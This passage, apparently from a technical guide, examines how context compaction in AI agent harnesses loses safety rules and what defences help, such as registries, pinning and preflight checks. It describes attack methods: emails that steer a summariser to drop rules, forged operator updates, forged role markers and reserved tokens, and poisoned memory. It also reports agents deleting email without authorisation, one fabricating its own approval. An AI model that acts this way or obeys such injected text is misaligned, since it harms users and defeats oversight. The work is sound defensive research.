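Compaction threatens the Hamburg instruction much more than the domain rule, because the domain rule is in the system prompt, which a well-built harness sends in full with every call. Santos-Grueiro measured the effect of placement by replaying two sets of snapshots: 1,672 from customer-service tasks, run through the context managers of AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework, and 324 from coding agents running on OpenHands, an open-source framework. The replay put the same rule either in a protected system-level position or in an early message of the task history, then raised the pressure, the ratio of competing material to available space, from 0.5 to 3.

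While the protected rule always survived, the fate of the one in the task history depended on how the framework shortened text:

| How the framework shortens the history | Rule survives at pressure 0.5 | At pressure 1 | At pressure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, fixed number of recent messages | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AutoGen, token limit | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keep the beginning and the end | 43% | 15% | 0% |
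| OpenHands, drop older events | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarise older events | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the rule survived in a weaker form. Two other configurations kept the rule at every level, but only because they let the text exceed the budget. The replay used recorded message lengths, so it shows how these strategies treat a message in a given position. It does not measure the quality of real summaries.

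*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether the effect of compaction depends on where a rule is placed. Three models received the same rule by different routes, and the harness then compacted the history. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came in a user message, 45 points when it came from stored memory, and 33 points when it came from a tool result. The rate did not rise when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved.

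Chen also found that a harness that kept the oldest turn along with the most recent ones produced no violations, while one that kept only recent turns had a 38% violation rate. Keeping the oldest turn can save a rule only if the rule is in that turn, as it was in Chen's scenarios, so this result does not necessarily contradict the third row of the table above, where AutoGen's version of the strategy lost most rules. The strategy would not save an instruction that the employee gives in the middle of the morning.

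### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

Chen's main experiment measures how losing a rule affects what the agent does. Each scenario starts with a rule, continues with a long stretch of ordinary work, and ends with a request that breaks the rule. The agent has to answer with a single tool call, which ordinary code checks for a violation. In the task that uses the mail assistant's domain rule, for example, the code checks for an outside recipient. Seven models each went through nine tasks three times under each of seven conditions, which gives 1,323 episodes in total but only 27 per model in each condition.

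No model broke the rule when it was visible in the full history. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes overall. The rate was 59% each for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 30% for Qwen3.6-27B, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. In a second run with five of these models and twice as many repetitions, the rate rose by 37 percentage points after compaction (95% confidence interval 31 to 43). Models that never received the rule carried out the request in 47% of episodes, so compaction removed almost two thirds of the rule's effect on average.

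For five of the models, an independent judge checked whether each summary still contained the rule, including summaries from trials in which an attacker interfered. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary omitted it. A summary that omits a rule may be poor in other ways too, so Chen tested the rule's effect directly by editing a summary for GLM-5.1. The model committed violations in 60% of cases without the rule and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary.

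A very long history weakens a rule even if the harness removes nothing. Wang and colleagues gave a tool-using agent uncompressed histories of about 100,000 tokens and found that it obeyed the constraint in 73.4% of cases, compared with 99.7% when they placed the constraint directly after a summary. Compaction reduced compliance far more. When the agent had only the summary, it obeyed in 31.8% of cases, hardly more than the 27.8% without any constraint. Chen argues that the length of the history does not cause the violations, because GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, but that history is too short to settle the question.

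The model that writes the summary need not be the one that acts on it. Chen had three models act on one another's summaries, 15 times for each pairing, and recorded how often they broke the rule:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed immune in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in 53% of cases when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, so its earlier result evidently came from the way it summarises. The agent also matters. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted, so Chen goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. An operator who hands summarisation to a cheaper model should still treat that as a change to the assistant's safety and test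 it accordingly.

The kind of rule mattered even more. Five of the tasks involved company rules that no model could guess, such as a $100 purchase limit or the ban on external mail. The other four involved things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the company rules (62 for the external mail ban) and by 6 for the others. Chen attributes the difference to the model's training, which makes up for the loss of a widely shared norm but not of a local one. An operator who tests compaction only with obviously dangerous requests will therefore see little increase in violations.

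Chen found the same effect with context managers that developers use. With a summarising memory in LangGraph, a popular agent framework, DeepSeek's rate of violations rose from 0% to 65%. With LangMem, a memory library from LangGraph's developer, DeepSeek's rate reached 95% and GLM's reached 70%. AutoGen's buffer of recent messages always discarded the rule, and DeepSeek then broke it every time. Each result comes from 20 runs of Chen's own scenarios. The results establish that the software can lose a rule this way, but give little indication of how often it does so in ordinary use.

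Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's account. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b had to go through 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and suggest which to delete. The user told it not to act until instructed. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's summary prompt. A scripted user then sent a short message such as "Continue", which did not authorise the agent to act. The researchers ran the task up to the compaction 20 times and continued from each summary five times, using a different message each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

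The agent had not deleted anything before the compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the instruction and in 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it. Five sessions share each summary, so the evidence is weaker than 100 independent trials would be.

The researchers then repeated all 100 continuations with the instruction restated in the first message after the compaction. The agent still deleted email in 13 of them. In one, it generated something like an approval itself and went ahead. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Chen's agents, by contrast, never broke a rule that had survived in the summary. This may be because a summary can change the task as well as lose the rule. In a session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary turned a request for suggestions into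 a task to delete promotional mail, so the agent would have had to weigh a restated instruction against that task.

The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because her agent may have failed for some other reason. When an agent breaks a rule after a compaction, the timing is weak evidence that the compaction was the cause. In the programming tasks that Salle and colleagues ran, cheating began before the first compaction, while the rules against it were still in the prompt.

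### Why another experiment found no unsafe actions

Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe proposals in 90 trials, which seems to contradict all this. The result is less firm than it looks, because the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of those trials and the rest were comparisons. If the true rate of unsafe proposals without the rule were 14%, 20 trials would still produce none about one time in twenty. In addition, 21 of the 90 trials ended in malformed output and gave no information.

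The final requests were different too. Chen's scenarios end with a request for the forbidden act itself. Santos-Grueiro used neutral requests, which an agent could fulfil without breaking any rule, and in 60 of the 90 trials the agents did so. A separate set of Santos-Grueiro's trials compares the two kinds of request directly. It records how often a model carried out a forbidden action in a sandbox, a simulated environment where the action does no harm:

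| Task | Final request | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access control | Neutral | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Cloud access control | In conflict with the rule | 0 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Document disclosure | Neutral | 0 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Document disclosure | In conflict with the rule | 0 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

The models acted wrongly in 5 of 48 neutral trials and 11 of 48 conflicting ones when the rule was absent, and in none when it was present. The counts are small, and Santos-Grueiro treats these trials as supplementary, not as evidence of cause, but the results are consistent with Chen's.

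In all 90 trials, the tool descriptions also contained indirect cues to the policy. If the description of the mail assistant's send tool mentions that outside recipients need approval, a model can work out much of the domain rule from that. The type of rule may have helped as well. The cloud task in the supplementary trials tempts the model to disable access controls, and compaction caused no increase in violations in Chen's similar task either, which involves disabling audit logs.

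So the two studies are compatible. A missing rule removes one obstacle to a forbidden action, but something must still prompt the model to take it. An explicit request can do this, and so can a summary. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted email in 30 sessions even though the request, "Continue", was neutral.

### How often this happens in practice

None of the four studies, all preprints, measures how often assistants in ordinary use lose a rule and then break it. In most of the experiments, the researchers forced the harness to shorten the history. In Santos-Grueiro's original recordings, the highest pressure was 0.044 for the customer-service tasks and 0.113 for the coding agents, so even the fullest recording left almost nine tenths of the space free. Every loss in the replay occurred because the replay raised the pressure artificially.

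Salle and colleagues set compaction to start at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, although two of their models could take about a million. Agents usually compact when the context window is 90% to 95% full, a setting at which these tasks would rarely have triggered compaction.

Chen compacted much shorter histories and gave the summariser a tight word limit. As Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The 300-word result is more realistic for short histories, because a product that summarised a working day in 15 words would be useless. For long histories it is probably too optimistic, since the summaries in ConPACT ran to several hundred tokens and still lost most constraints.

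Long sessions are riskier because the harness may compact many times. In Chen's experiment, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. With the earliest trigger, Salle and colleagues counted an average of 15 compactions per run for GPT-5.4 and 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex. An operator who compacts early to save money therefore loses some of the protection of a large context window.

### Text that steers the summariser

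A summariser reads the whole history, including emails from strangers. An attacker can therefore use an email to try to make the summariser leave out a safety rule before someone makes a request that the rule would have stopped.

Chen tested two versions of the attack, both of which assume that the attacker controls only content the agent reads. One adds a large amount of harmless-looking material to crowd the rule out of the summary. The other adds a short instruction to the summariser to omit the rule. Across the seven models, violations occurred in 26% of episodes with the bulk material and 28% with the short instruction. The rate was 30% with compaction alone, so on average the attacks did not increase violations.

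The attacks affected models that had otherwise done well. GLM's rate rose from 0% to 22% with the short text, and Gemini's rose from 4% to 19% with the bulk material. Claude's rate fell from 19% to 0% under both attacks. These differences are uncertain because each rate is based on only 27 episodes.

A single fixed text is a weak test of what an attacker could do. Chen also tried several phrasings against three models on the company-specific rules and recorded the most effective one for each model. Violations reached 100% for DeepSeek, 85% for GLM and 65% for Claude. The same long document without any instruction to the summariser already produced 85%, 40% and 40%, so the instruction added 15, 45 and 25 percentage points. Picking the best of several phrasings tends to exaggerate an effect in small samples, but an attacker can also pick the most effective phrasing, and Chen expects an automated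 search to find stronger ones.

A prompt that marked the incoming text as untrusted did not reduce violations. The violation rate was 43% after plain compaction and 45% under attack, compared with 40% and 42% without the marking. Marking may make the model more cautious about the stranger's email, but it cannot restore a rule that is missing from the summary. When Chen pinned the rule so that the summariser could not drop it, violations stopped under both original attacks.

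## Checking before each call that every safety instruction is present

Pinning excludes a rule from summarisation, but the harness still has to fit the rule into every prompt. A preflight check tests whether it has done so just before each call. Ordinary code searches the outgoing text for every instruction now in force, and if one is missing, the harness does not call the model.

### The check step by step

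The procedure below follows a reference design by Santos-Grueiro, with the comparison of digests written out as a separate step:

1. The harness keeps a registry of rules outside the conversation, where neither truncation nor compaction can reach it. Each entry holds an identifier, the exact wording, a digest, the issuer, the actions and objects that the rule covers, and any condition that ends it.
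2. Before a call, the harness selects every rule that could apply to anything the model might do next.
3. It counts the tokens in those rules. If they exceed the space reserved for rules, it stops.
4. It cuts or summarises the rest of the text until that fits in the remaining space.
5. It inserts the selected rules word for word, each with its identifier.
6. It looks up each identifier in the finished prompt and compares the digest of the text beside it with the digest in the registry.
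7. It writes a manifest, a record of what it required and what it found.
8. It calls the model only if every selected rule passed step 6.

In step 2, the harness combines the rules for every action that the available tools permit:

required rules = rules for action 1 ∪ rules for action 2 ∪ … ∪ rules for action n

The mail assistant can send mail, so the Hamburg instruction goes into the prompt even when the employee only wants a summary. The later steps can detect a missing instruction only if it is in this required set. If the company adds a tool for sharing documents by link and nobody lists the Hamburg instruction under it, a call that offers only that tool will pass the check without the instruction.

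Each entry also has to make sense by itself. The employee may have said "don't write to them until it's signed", which was clear at eleven but becomes unclear once the harness has summarised the messages around it. Santos-Grueiro recommends stable identifiers instead of pronouns, so the entry would keep the employee's sentence and add the Hamburg office's staff directory entry and the lease's contract number. This also guards against misbinding, because the contract number ties the rule to the lease rather than the supply contract.

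The manifest records the identifiers of the required rules and of those found, their digests, the number of tokens used for rules and for other text, and whether the harness stopped. Santos-Grueiro measures preservation as the share of required rules that are visible in the prompt. The check should pass only when this share is 1, so a prompt with 11 of 12 rules, a share of 0.92, should fail. A manifest would have shown whether Summer Yue's agent still had her instruction in its prompt when it deleted her email.

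### Working out the space

Suppose the company moves the mail assistant to a cheaper model with a context window of 128,000 tokens. The system prompt, the tool definitions and the employee's request take up 12,000, and the harness reserves 8,000 for the answer. The rules selected from the registry come to 1,500 tokens. By three o'clock, emails, search results and earlier replies total 140,000 tokens.

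effective budget = 128,000 − 12,000 − 8,000 = 108,000

data budget = effective budget − selected rules = 108,000 − 1,500 = 106,500

pressure = data ÷ data budget = 140,000 ÷ 106,500 ≈ 1.31

The harness must remove at least 33,500 tokens, about 24% of the data, and none of them can come from the rules. The rules make up only about 1% of the competing text, so dropping them would save almost nothing.

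Each rule should be counted only once. The domain rule is in the system prompt, so it counts toward the 12,000 tokens of overhead. The Hamburg instruction comes from the registry, so it counts toward the 1,500 tokens.

Step 3 also needs a limit on how many tokens the rules can use. If the operator sets it at 2,000, the present 1,500 tokens of rules fit. If the registry grows to 2,300, the harness stops, even though it could have made room by dropping one long email. The limit prevents a growing registry from gradually displacing task content, because somebody has to raise it deliberately before the rules can take more space.

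The harness should count tokens with the model's own tokenizer, because a word count can be well off. The provider may also accept fewer tokens than the advertised window. GPT-5.4-mini has a documented limit of 400,000 tokens, but Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface rejected inputs of about 300,000 and some of about 250,000. They settled on 220,000. They suspect an undisclosed system prompt, but the same errors would occur if OpenAI reserved a large part of the window for output. An operator should find the real limit by experiment and leave a margin below it.

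### When the rules themselves do not fit

A harness that protects its rules from the summariser can still leave some out for lack of room. Santos-Grueiro tested several ways of assembling a prompt on 48 constructed cases with little space for rules. The tests didn't use a model because they only checked what the harness would have sent.

| How the harness handles rules | Calls with an applicable rule missing | Stops | Stops although the applicable rules would have fitted |
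|---|---|---|---|
| Pins or copies the applicable rules | 25 | 0 | – |
| Copies them, with some extra space | 20 | 0 | – |
| Pins or copies them, with a preflight check | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Copies every rule in the registry | 48 | 0 | – |
| Copies every rule, with a preflight check | 0 | 48 | 23 |
| ControlCapsule, long form | 0 | 31 | 6 |
| ControlCapsule, compact form | 0 | 27 | 2 |

Without the check, the harness would have called the model with an incomplete set of rules in 25 of the 48 cases and raised no alarm. With the check, it stopped in those 25 cases. This improvement follows almost by definition, since the check blocks any call with an incomplete set. The needless stops are more informative. When the harness copied every rule, whether or not it applied, it stopped all 48 calls, though 23 of them could have gone ahead with only the applicable rules. The assistant's usability therefore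 depends on careful selection in step 2.

In ControlCapsule, Santos-Grueiro's fuller design, each rule is a structured record with fields for the actor, action, object and condition. These fields use extra tokens, which causes more stops. Santos-Grueiro claims no measured advantage for ControlCapsule over plain copying with a preflight check, and considers the simpler method sufficient where an operator can reliably identify the applicable rules and enforce limits on actions elsewhere.

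Santos-Grueiro built the cases to create a shortage, so they don't indicate how often real rules overflow. Overflow is probably rare for an assistant with a few dozen short rules and a window of 128,000 tokens. It becomes more likely if the registry contains whole policy documents, or if a small model with a short window does part of the work.

Santos-Grueiro lists four ways to continue after the harness stops: split the task, obtain more space, refer the matter to a person, or block outside actions. For the mail assistant, blocking outside actions is often the easiest. The harness withdraws the tool for sending mail, and the assistant goes on sorting and summarising. The rules about sending no longer apply, so the set of required instructions is smaller and may fit in the available space.

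An outsider cannot easily force the assistant to stop. Very long emails leave less room for other data but don't lengthen the rules, so the assistant loses access to some old mail and keeps its instructions.

### Pinned rules and forged updates

In Chen's tests, a defence called Constraint Pinning stopped both original attacks. The harness copies the rules into a buffer that compaction does not touch, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that the result still contains them in substance. Pinning also prevented every violation after plain compaction. In the larger run with five models, the violation rate was again zero, with a confidence interval reaching 1.4%. Pinning worked with all four methods of shortening the history that Chen tried. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

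Repeating a rule after every compaction might make a model refuse too much. To test this, Chen gave three models seven permitted tasks, such as mailing an internal address or buying something under the spending limit, with 84 trials per condition. The models completed 99% of the tasks when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in the ordinary history. Chen suggests that an explicit rule helps a model tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. All the tasks were clearly permitted, so the results show little about how pinning affects requests near the boundary of what the rule allows.

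An attacker who cannot remove a pinned rule can try to cancel it. Chen tested this with 60 trials per condition:

| Attempt | Violations with pinning |
|---|---|
| A tool result announces that the policy no longer applies, and the harness then summarises it | 2% |
| The harness pins the rule among 15 unrelated ones | 0% |
| A recent message imitates an operator's update and claims to supersede pinned policies | 17% |
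| The same message, but the pinned rule carries a note that conversation and tool content cannot override it | 10% |

The second row tests overload rather than an attack, and the rule still worked. The forged update was more successful because it was in recent text that the harness had not yet summarised. The added note seems to have helped a little, but 17% and 10% of 60 trials are only about ten and six violations, and chance could easily produce that difference.

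A preflight check would pass in all of these trials because the rule was in the prompt word for word, even though a message next to it claimed the authority to replace it. Chen concludes that a model cannot reliably tell a real announcement from a fake one as long as operators announce changes in the same stream of tokens as everything else, and that fixing this requires a trusted channel outside the prompt. For the mail assistant, administrators would change the registry through an authenticated request and never through a message. The harness could then treat any "policy update" in the conversation as false, although the model may still treat it as real.

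### Collecting rules from the conversation

The harness can pin the Hamburg instruction only if the system detects it when the employee types it. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check each user message for an instruction meant to last. The model's input is the message, the assistant's previous reply (to resolve phrases like "do that from now on"), and the existing registry (to avoid duplicates). It returns a one-sentence version of the instruction and the words it is based on. After a compaction, the harness appends the registry to the summary.

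The extractor captured 93.7% of the constraints in the histories of tool-using agents, 95.1% in research sessions and 90.3% in chats. A downstream model choosing between a compliant and a non-compliant answer then chose the compliant one in 93% to 96% of cases, compared with about 54% when it had only the summary. When the researchers appended the original constraint themselves, the result differed by at most about two percentage points. Processing a 100,000-token history took at most about 13 seconds, even for chats with an average of 257 user messages.

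The extractor did worst on constraints about actions, such as "don't send any emails on my behalf". It captured 88% of these on average and 83% in the chats, so some of an employee's instructions would still go unrecorded. A preflight check cannot detect these omissions because the missing rules never entered the registry.

Part of the cause may be the extractor's prompt, which tells the model that most messages contain no lasting constraint and that it should discard uncertain cases. This keeps the registry short, but an operator may prefer to keep uncertain cases when they involve safety rules. An unnecessary entry uses some tokens and perhaps causes a refused request, whereas a missed one leaves the assistant without the rule. The retention figures do not measure how many unnecessary entries the extractor makes, so an operator who loosens the prompt has to count them separately. The application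 could also show the employee each new entry for immediate correction.

The extractor reads only user messages, so a stranger's email cannot add a rule to the registry or fill it with hundreds of rules until the harness stops. This protection fails if the employee pastes the email into the chat, because the extractor then treats the stranger's words as the employee's.

### Exact matching or a judging model

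Because the harness inserts the rules itself, step 6 can require an exact match, and a failed match indicates a software fault rather than a harmless paraphrase. The harness has to check the place where it inserts the rules. If it searches the whole prompt, it may find the Hamburg instruction quoted in a stranger's email even though the real one is missing. Searching for a keyword is also unreliable, since "Hamburg" also appears in a summary that ties the rule to the wrong contract. As with the system prompt, comparing the whole block is safest, and it also catches an added line such as "the following rules have expired".

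A rule that exists only in a summary needs a judging model instead, because the summariser will probably have reworded it. It is better to ask the judge whether the summary permits anything that the original rule forbids than whether it covers the same topic. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a rule that allows the agent to delete artifacts only after a particular verification succeeds, which a summary turns into cleaning them up "when appropriate". Both versions concern deletion, so a judge that looks only for the topic would miss the change.

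Judges also disagree with each other. Chen had three models from different families assess 81 episodes, and pairs of them agreed in 62% to 83% of cases. One of the three marked every rule as lost, which made it useless as a judge. A simple keyword search agreed with the main judge in 83% of cases. Agreement was much higher in Wang and colleagues' study, where their judge, GPT-5.4, gave the same verdict as Gemini 3.5 Flash on 98.5% of 1,985 summaries. They gave GPT-5.4 detailed criteria, and many of the summaries had dropped the constraint altogether, which is easy to detect.

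Checking 12 rules after each of 20 compactions takes 240 verdicts, and two judges with 98.5% agreement would disagree on about three or four of them. Each verdict also requires a model call. The summary may contain text from a hostile email, such as a claim that all standing rules remain in place, which could mislead the judge.

It is safer for the model to report what it finds and for code to make the decision. For each identifier in the registry, the model returns the passage it identifies as expressing the rule, or nothing. Code then confirms that the report covers every identifier and that each passage occurs in the summary. If anything is missing or malformed, the harness inserts the original wording. The model cannot shorten the list of rules or approve the call, and if it wrongly reports a rule as missing, the only consequence is that the rule appears twice.

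The model's check can still accept a passage that does appear in the summary but is weaker than the original rule. The harness can avoid that risk by inserting the original wording every time, whatever the model reports. The model can then look for statements in the summary that contradict a rule, which an exact match cannot find. In the inbox experiment, for example, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete. If the model reports such a conflict, code can send the summary back for rewriting or ask the employee what the task was.

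### Comparing a summary with the agent's next steps

A summariser has to guess what the agent will need later. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the summary against the agent's next steps. While the summariser works, the agent carries on with the full history, usually for two to four steps. A judging model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints that the agent relied on in those steps, and whether it supports the same plan. The judge scores the summary out of ten. If the score is below seven, the system uses the judge's diagnosis to repair the summary before the agent switches to it. If the repair fails, the system pauses the agent and compacts again from the beginning.

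One failure that motivated the design resembles a safety rule being weakened. A coding agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone, but in the summary this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere. With the full history, the correct next step was to leave the second file alone and start testing, so comparing that step with the one taken from the summary can expose the error.

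The judge rejected between 1.0% and 3.5% of summaries in web research and between 5.4% and 8.5% in coding. The share of tasks that agents completed was 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary compaction in web research, and 2.6 to 8.8 points higher in coding. The agents also finished 11% to 40% sooner because they no longer waited for the summariser. When Chen and colleagues removed only the judge, the agents were still fast but completed hardly more tasks than with ordinary compaction, so the gain in accuracy came from the validation. Much smaller judge models worked nearly as well, which keeps the cost down.

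These experiments measured task completion, not whether safety rules survived, and the method can miss the loss of a rule because the rule may not apply for hours. If the assistant spends the next three steps sorting invoices, none of those steps depends on the Hamburg instruction, so a summary without it looks complete. Even among errors that did affect the agent's behaviour in the coding tasks, 12% first appeared after the third step. The comparison works well for facts and plans that the agent is currently using, but rules it isn't using yet still need pinning.

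### What providers and frameworks keep

How much of this checking an operator has to build depends on how the provider compacts and truncates context. OpenAI's *Compact a response* specifies that the service returns all user messages followed by a single compaction item. The Hamburg instruction is a user message, so it stays readable and the harness can search for it. A rule that the agent found in a company document can survive only in the compaction item, which the operator cannot read. The page does not mention developer messages among the returned items, so the operator should send the system prompt again and check that it is there.

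Where on-request compaction is available, Anthropic recommends it over automatic compaction. With on-request compaction, the application itself replaces the old messages with the summary, so it can run the preflight check just before the replacement. Automatic compaction happens in the middle of an ordinary request, and the provider drops everything before the summary.

AWS's *Compaction*, which documents automatic compaction for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, gives a default trigger of 150,000 tokens. It also lists an option to pause once the summary is ready. The pause is off by default, so unless the operator turns it on, the model continues from the summary before the harness can restore anything. A custom summary prompt completely replaces the default one, so if an operator writes one that covers only safety rules, the summariser is no longer told to record progress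 and next steps.

Automatic truncation is harder to check because the provider cuts the text after the request has left the harness. OpenAI has also changed where its automatic setting cuts. The service used to drop items from the middle of the conversation, according to the earlier wording in *Class Response.Truncation*, part of OpenAI's Java library documentation, but it now drops them from the beginning, according to the wording quoted in *Conversations API*. An operator who relied on the earlier behavior and put a rule in the opening message would now lose that rule first.

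In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the truncation setting cuts anything over about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, far below the models' limits. This is one unconfirmed report. Leaving the setting off avoids the possible problem, since the harness then does its own truncation.

*[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, codepointer's walkthrough of the OpenClaw assistant's code, describes a "pre-flight guard" that checks the size of the model's context window but not whether instructions are present. The guard refuses to run if the window is below 16,000 tokens and logs a warning if it is below 32,000. When an instruction file is too long, OpenClaw keeps the beginning and the end, in proportions of 70% and 20%, and puts a marker between them. A rule in the middle of a long file is therefore lost before the session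 begins.

OpenClaw also gives the agent an extra turn shortly before compaction to write important points to a file that later sessions load. This may well save the Hamburg instruction, but the agent decides what to write down, and no code checks that the instruction is in the file.

Inspect, a framework for testing models published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), starts compaction by default when the context window is 90% full. Its standard summary prompt covers the task, its current state, important discoveries and next steps, and operators can add their own instructions. According to Chen, Microsoft's Agent Framework preserves system messages during compaction.

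### Outdated rules and unwritten ones

Once the last signature on the lease arrives, the employee tells the assistant that it may now write to Hamburg. If the old prohibition stays in the registry, the harness will keep inserting it. The model then sees the permission once in the history but the prohibition prominently in every call, so it may refuse a legitimate request. The next compaction may remove the permission and leave only the prohibition. Wang and colleagues define a constraint as lasting until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends, but their extractor only adds entries.

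Removing a rule requires more care than adding one, because an attacker gains more from it. If the model had a tool for deleting entries, a stranger could send an email instructing it to delete one. The harness should accept a removal only from the person who issued the rule or someone with greater authority, and only through a route that the model does not control, such as a button in the application. For the Hamburg instruction, code could also look up the contract number and retire the rule when the company's records show the lease as signed. The harness should mark the entry as revoked and record the time, rather than delete it, so that an investigator can still interpret earlier manifests.

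If the harness loads the registry only once, in the morning, it will keep enforcing a rule revoked at noon and miss a rule added that afternoon. Every digest will still match, because the harness is comparing the prompt with its own old copy. It has to read the current registry before each call, or at least confirm that its copy has the latest version number.

Two current rules can also contradict each other. If another standing instruction tells the assistant to send every office a weekly report, the harness will insert both that instruction and the Hamburg one, and the check will pass. The model then has to choose between them, unless the registry gives each rule a priority, as Santos-Grueiro's design does.

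Pinning works only for rules that somebody can quote, as Chen acknowledges. If an employee deletes a client's name from three drafts in a row, a human colleague would conclude that the name should not appear in such mail. But the employee never stated a rule that could go in the registry, so the pattern will probably be lost at the next compaction. The assistant could propose a rule and ask the employee to confirm it, and the harness could then pin that rule.

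If a rule is vague, such as "be discreet about the reorganisation", the harness can store it, insert it on every call and match its digest, but the model still has to work out which emails the rule forbids.

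## Keeping untrusted text out of the instruction channel

A preflight check confirms that the rules are in the prompt, but nearby text can still weaken them. This happened when a developer message contained a supplier's claim that the company domain included the supplier's own domain. To prevent this, the harness has to control what enters the system and developer messages. Ordinary code can do this reliably if the harness knows where each piece of text came from, but it becomes harder once a model has rewritten the text.

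### How outside text gains authority

The simplest way for untrusted text to enter the system message is through a string template. A programmer writes the system message with gaps for the date, the employee's name and perhaps the latest email. The application fills the gaps before each call, so anything a stranger wrote in that email becomes part of the system message.

Some applications instead put the operator's instructions in the user role, alongside untrusted text. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) studies programs that write a whole conversation, roles included, in a template language called Handlebars and then send the result as a single user message. A forged turn in an email then has the same authority as the real instructions, because both arrive in the same role. Handlebars can escape inserted text by replacing characters that have a special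 meaning in web pages. This changes angle brackets but not square brackets, which some models use in their role markers. It also doesn't change a line that begins with "System:".

Forged role markers are a separate attack route because they can work even when the harness puts the email in the right message. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of prompt injection techniques, lists several kinds. An attacker can write a plain-text role label, imitate the chat template's own markers, present a paragraph as a system notice, or invent an earlier exchange in which the assistant already did what the attacker wants. An attacker can also disguise text as the result of a trusted tool. All of these exploit the conversational format that the model was trained to trust.

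Tool descriptions and rule files already have authority, so an attacker only has to change them. Santos-Grueiro found modified tool descriptions in 113 of the 1,000 agent recordings in ATBench, a public test set. In 65, the agent called a modified tool. These counts don't measure how common such cases are in practice. A digest check catches changes to tool descriptions and also to rule files, whose text is often the only safeguard. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of coding agents' rule files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

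Saved memories let outside text return long after the harness has discarded the original. Shah and Kathrotia describe an attack in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions it found there, and later recalled them on other websites, where they bypassed permission checks. The attacker never accessed the memory store directly. A summary can also carry outside text forward within a single session. When a summariser combines an employee's requests and a stranger's email into one text, the reader may have no way to tell who said what.

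### Four checks in ordinary code

The harness can close most of these routes with the following steps:

1. It keeps every piece of text as an object with separate fields for role, source and content. It never joins pieces from different sources into one string.
2. When text arrives from outside, the harness attaches a provenance label that records where the text came from and how far to trust it.
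3. Before each call, it goes through every segment of the system and developer messages. If any segment has an untrusted label, it rejects the message.
4. When the template and tokenizer turn the messages into tokens, any control markers inside the content become ordinary characters.

Hosted models accept a list of messages with roles, so the first step with them is mostly to use that list instead of building a string.

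The harness must label the source of a text based on how it retrieved the text, never on claims in the text itself. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of a simple check that relied on such claims. An attacker could get most of the suspicious runs past it by adding a single line. Tying each tool result to the call that the harness had issued prevented this. For example, if an email contains the words "source: company directory, verified", the harness still labels it as outside mail, because the mail-reading tool returned it and the sender's address is not the company's.

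Step 3 depends on labels that a careless programmer can lose. If someone copies content into a new object without its label, and the software treats unlabelled text as trusted, the check will pass. The software should therefore treat unlabelled text as untrusted.

Under Santos-Grueiro's requirement, changing the untrusted content may change the data in the prompt but must not change the control text, as long as the rules fit in their reserved space. An operator can test this without labels by assembling the same call twice, once with the real emails and once with different text in their place. If the system and developer messages differ between the two, untrusted text has leaked into them. The test only finds leaks on the calls the operator tries, so it belongs in the release tests, while the label check runs on every call.

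### Control markers in an email

The markers in a chat template are usually reserved tokens, single entries in the model's vocabulary that ordinary writing does not produce. But many tokenizers convert a marker's text into the reserved token wherever it appears, including in the middle of an email. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) examined 256 chat tokenizers from among the most downloaded open models, and all of them let text in a user message produce a reserved token.

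The usual advice is to switch on an option that encodes special tokens in content as ordinary text. With the option on, 56.6% of the tokenizers were still open to forgery, including 84.7% of Qwen's and 72.2% of DeepSeek's, but none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI. The option covers only the tokens that a model's publisher has declared special, and many publishers leave out the markers around tool calls, tool responses and the model's reasoning. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found the same omission in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. An operator who runs an open model therefore needs to test the option with every marker in the template, especially those around tool output, which can contain text from strangers, such as emails.

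Yang and colleagues propose a complete fix. Tokenizers find reserved tokens by looking up strings in a table, so they removed the table from the encoder that handles message content. A separate layer writes the template's own markers directly as token numbers. If E is the content encoder and C is the set of reserved tokens that the template uses, this guarantees that

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

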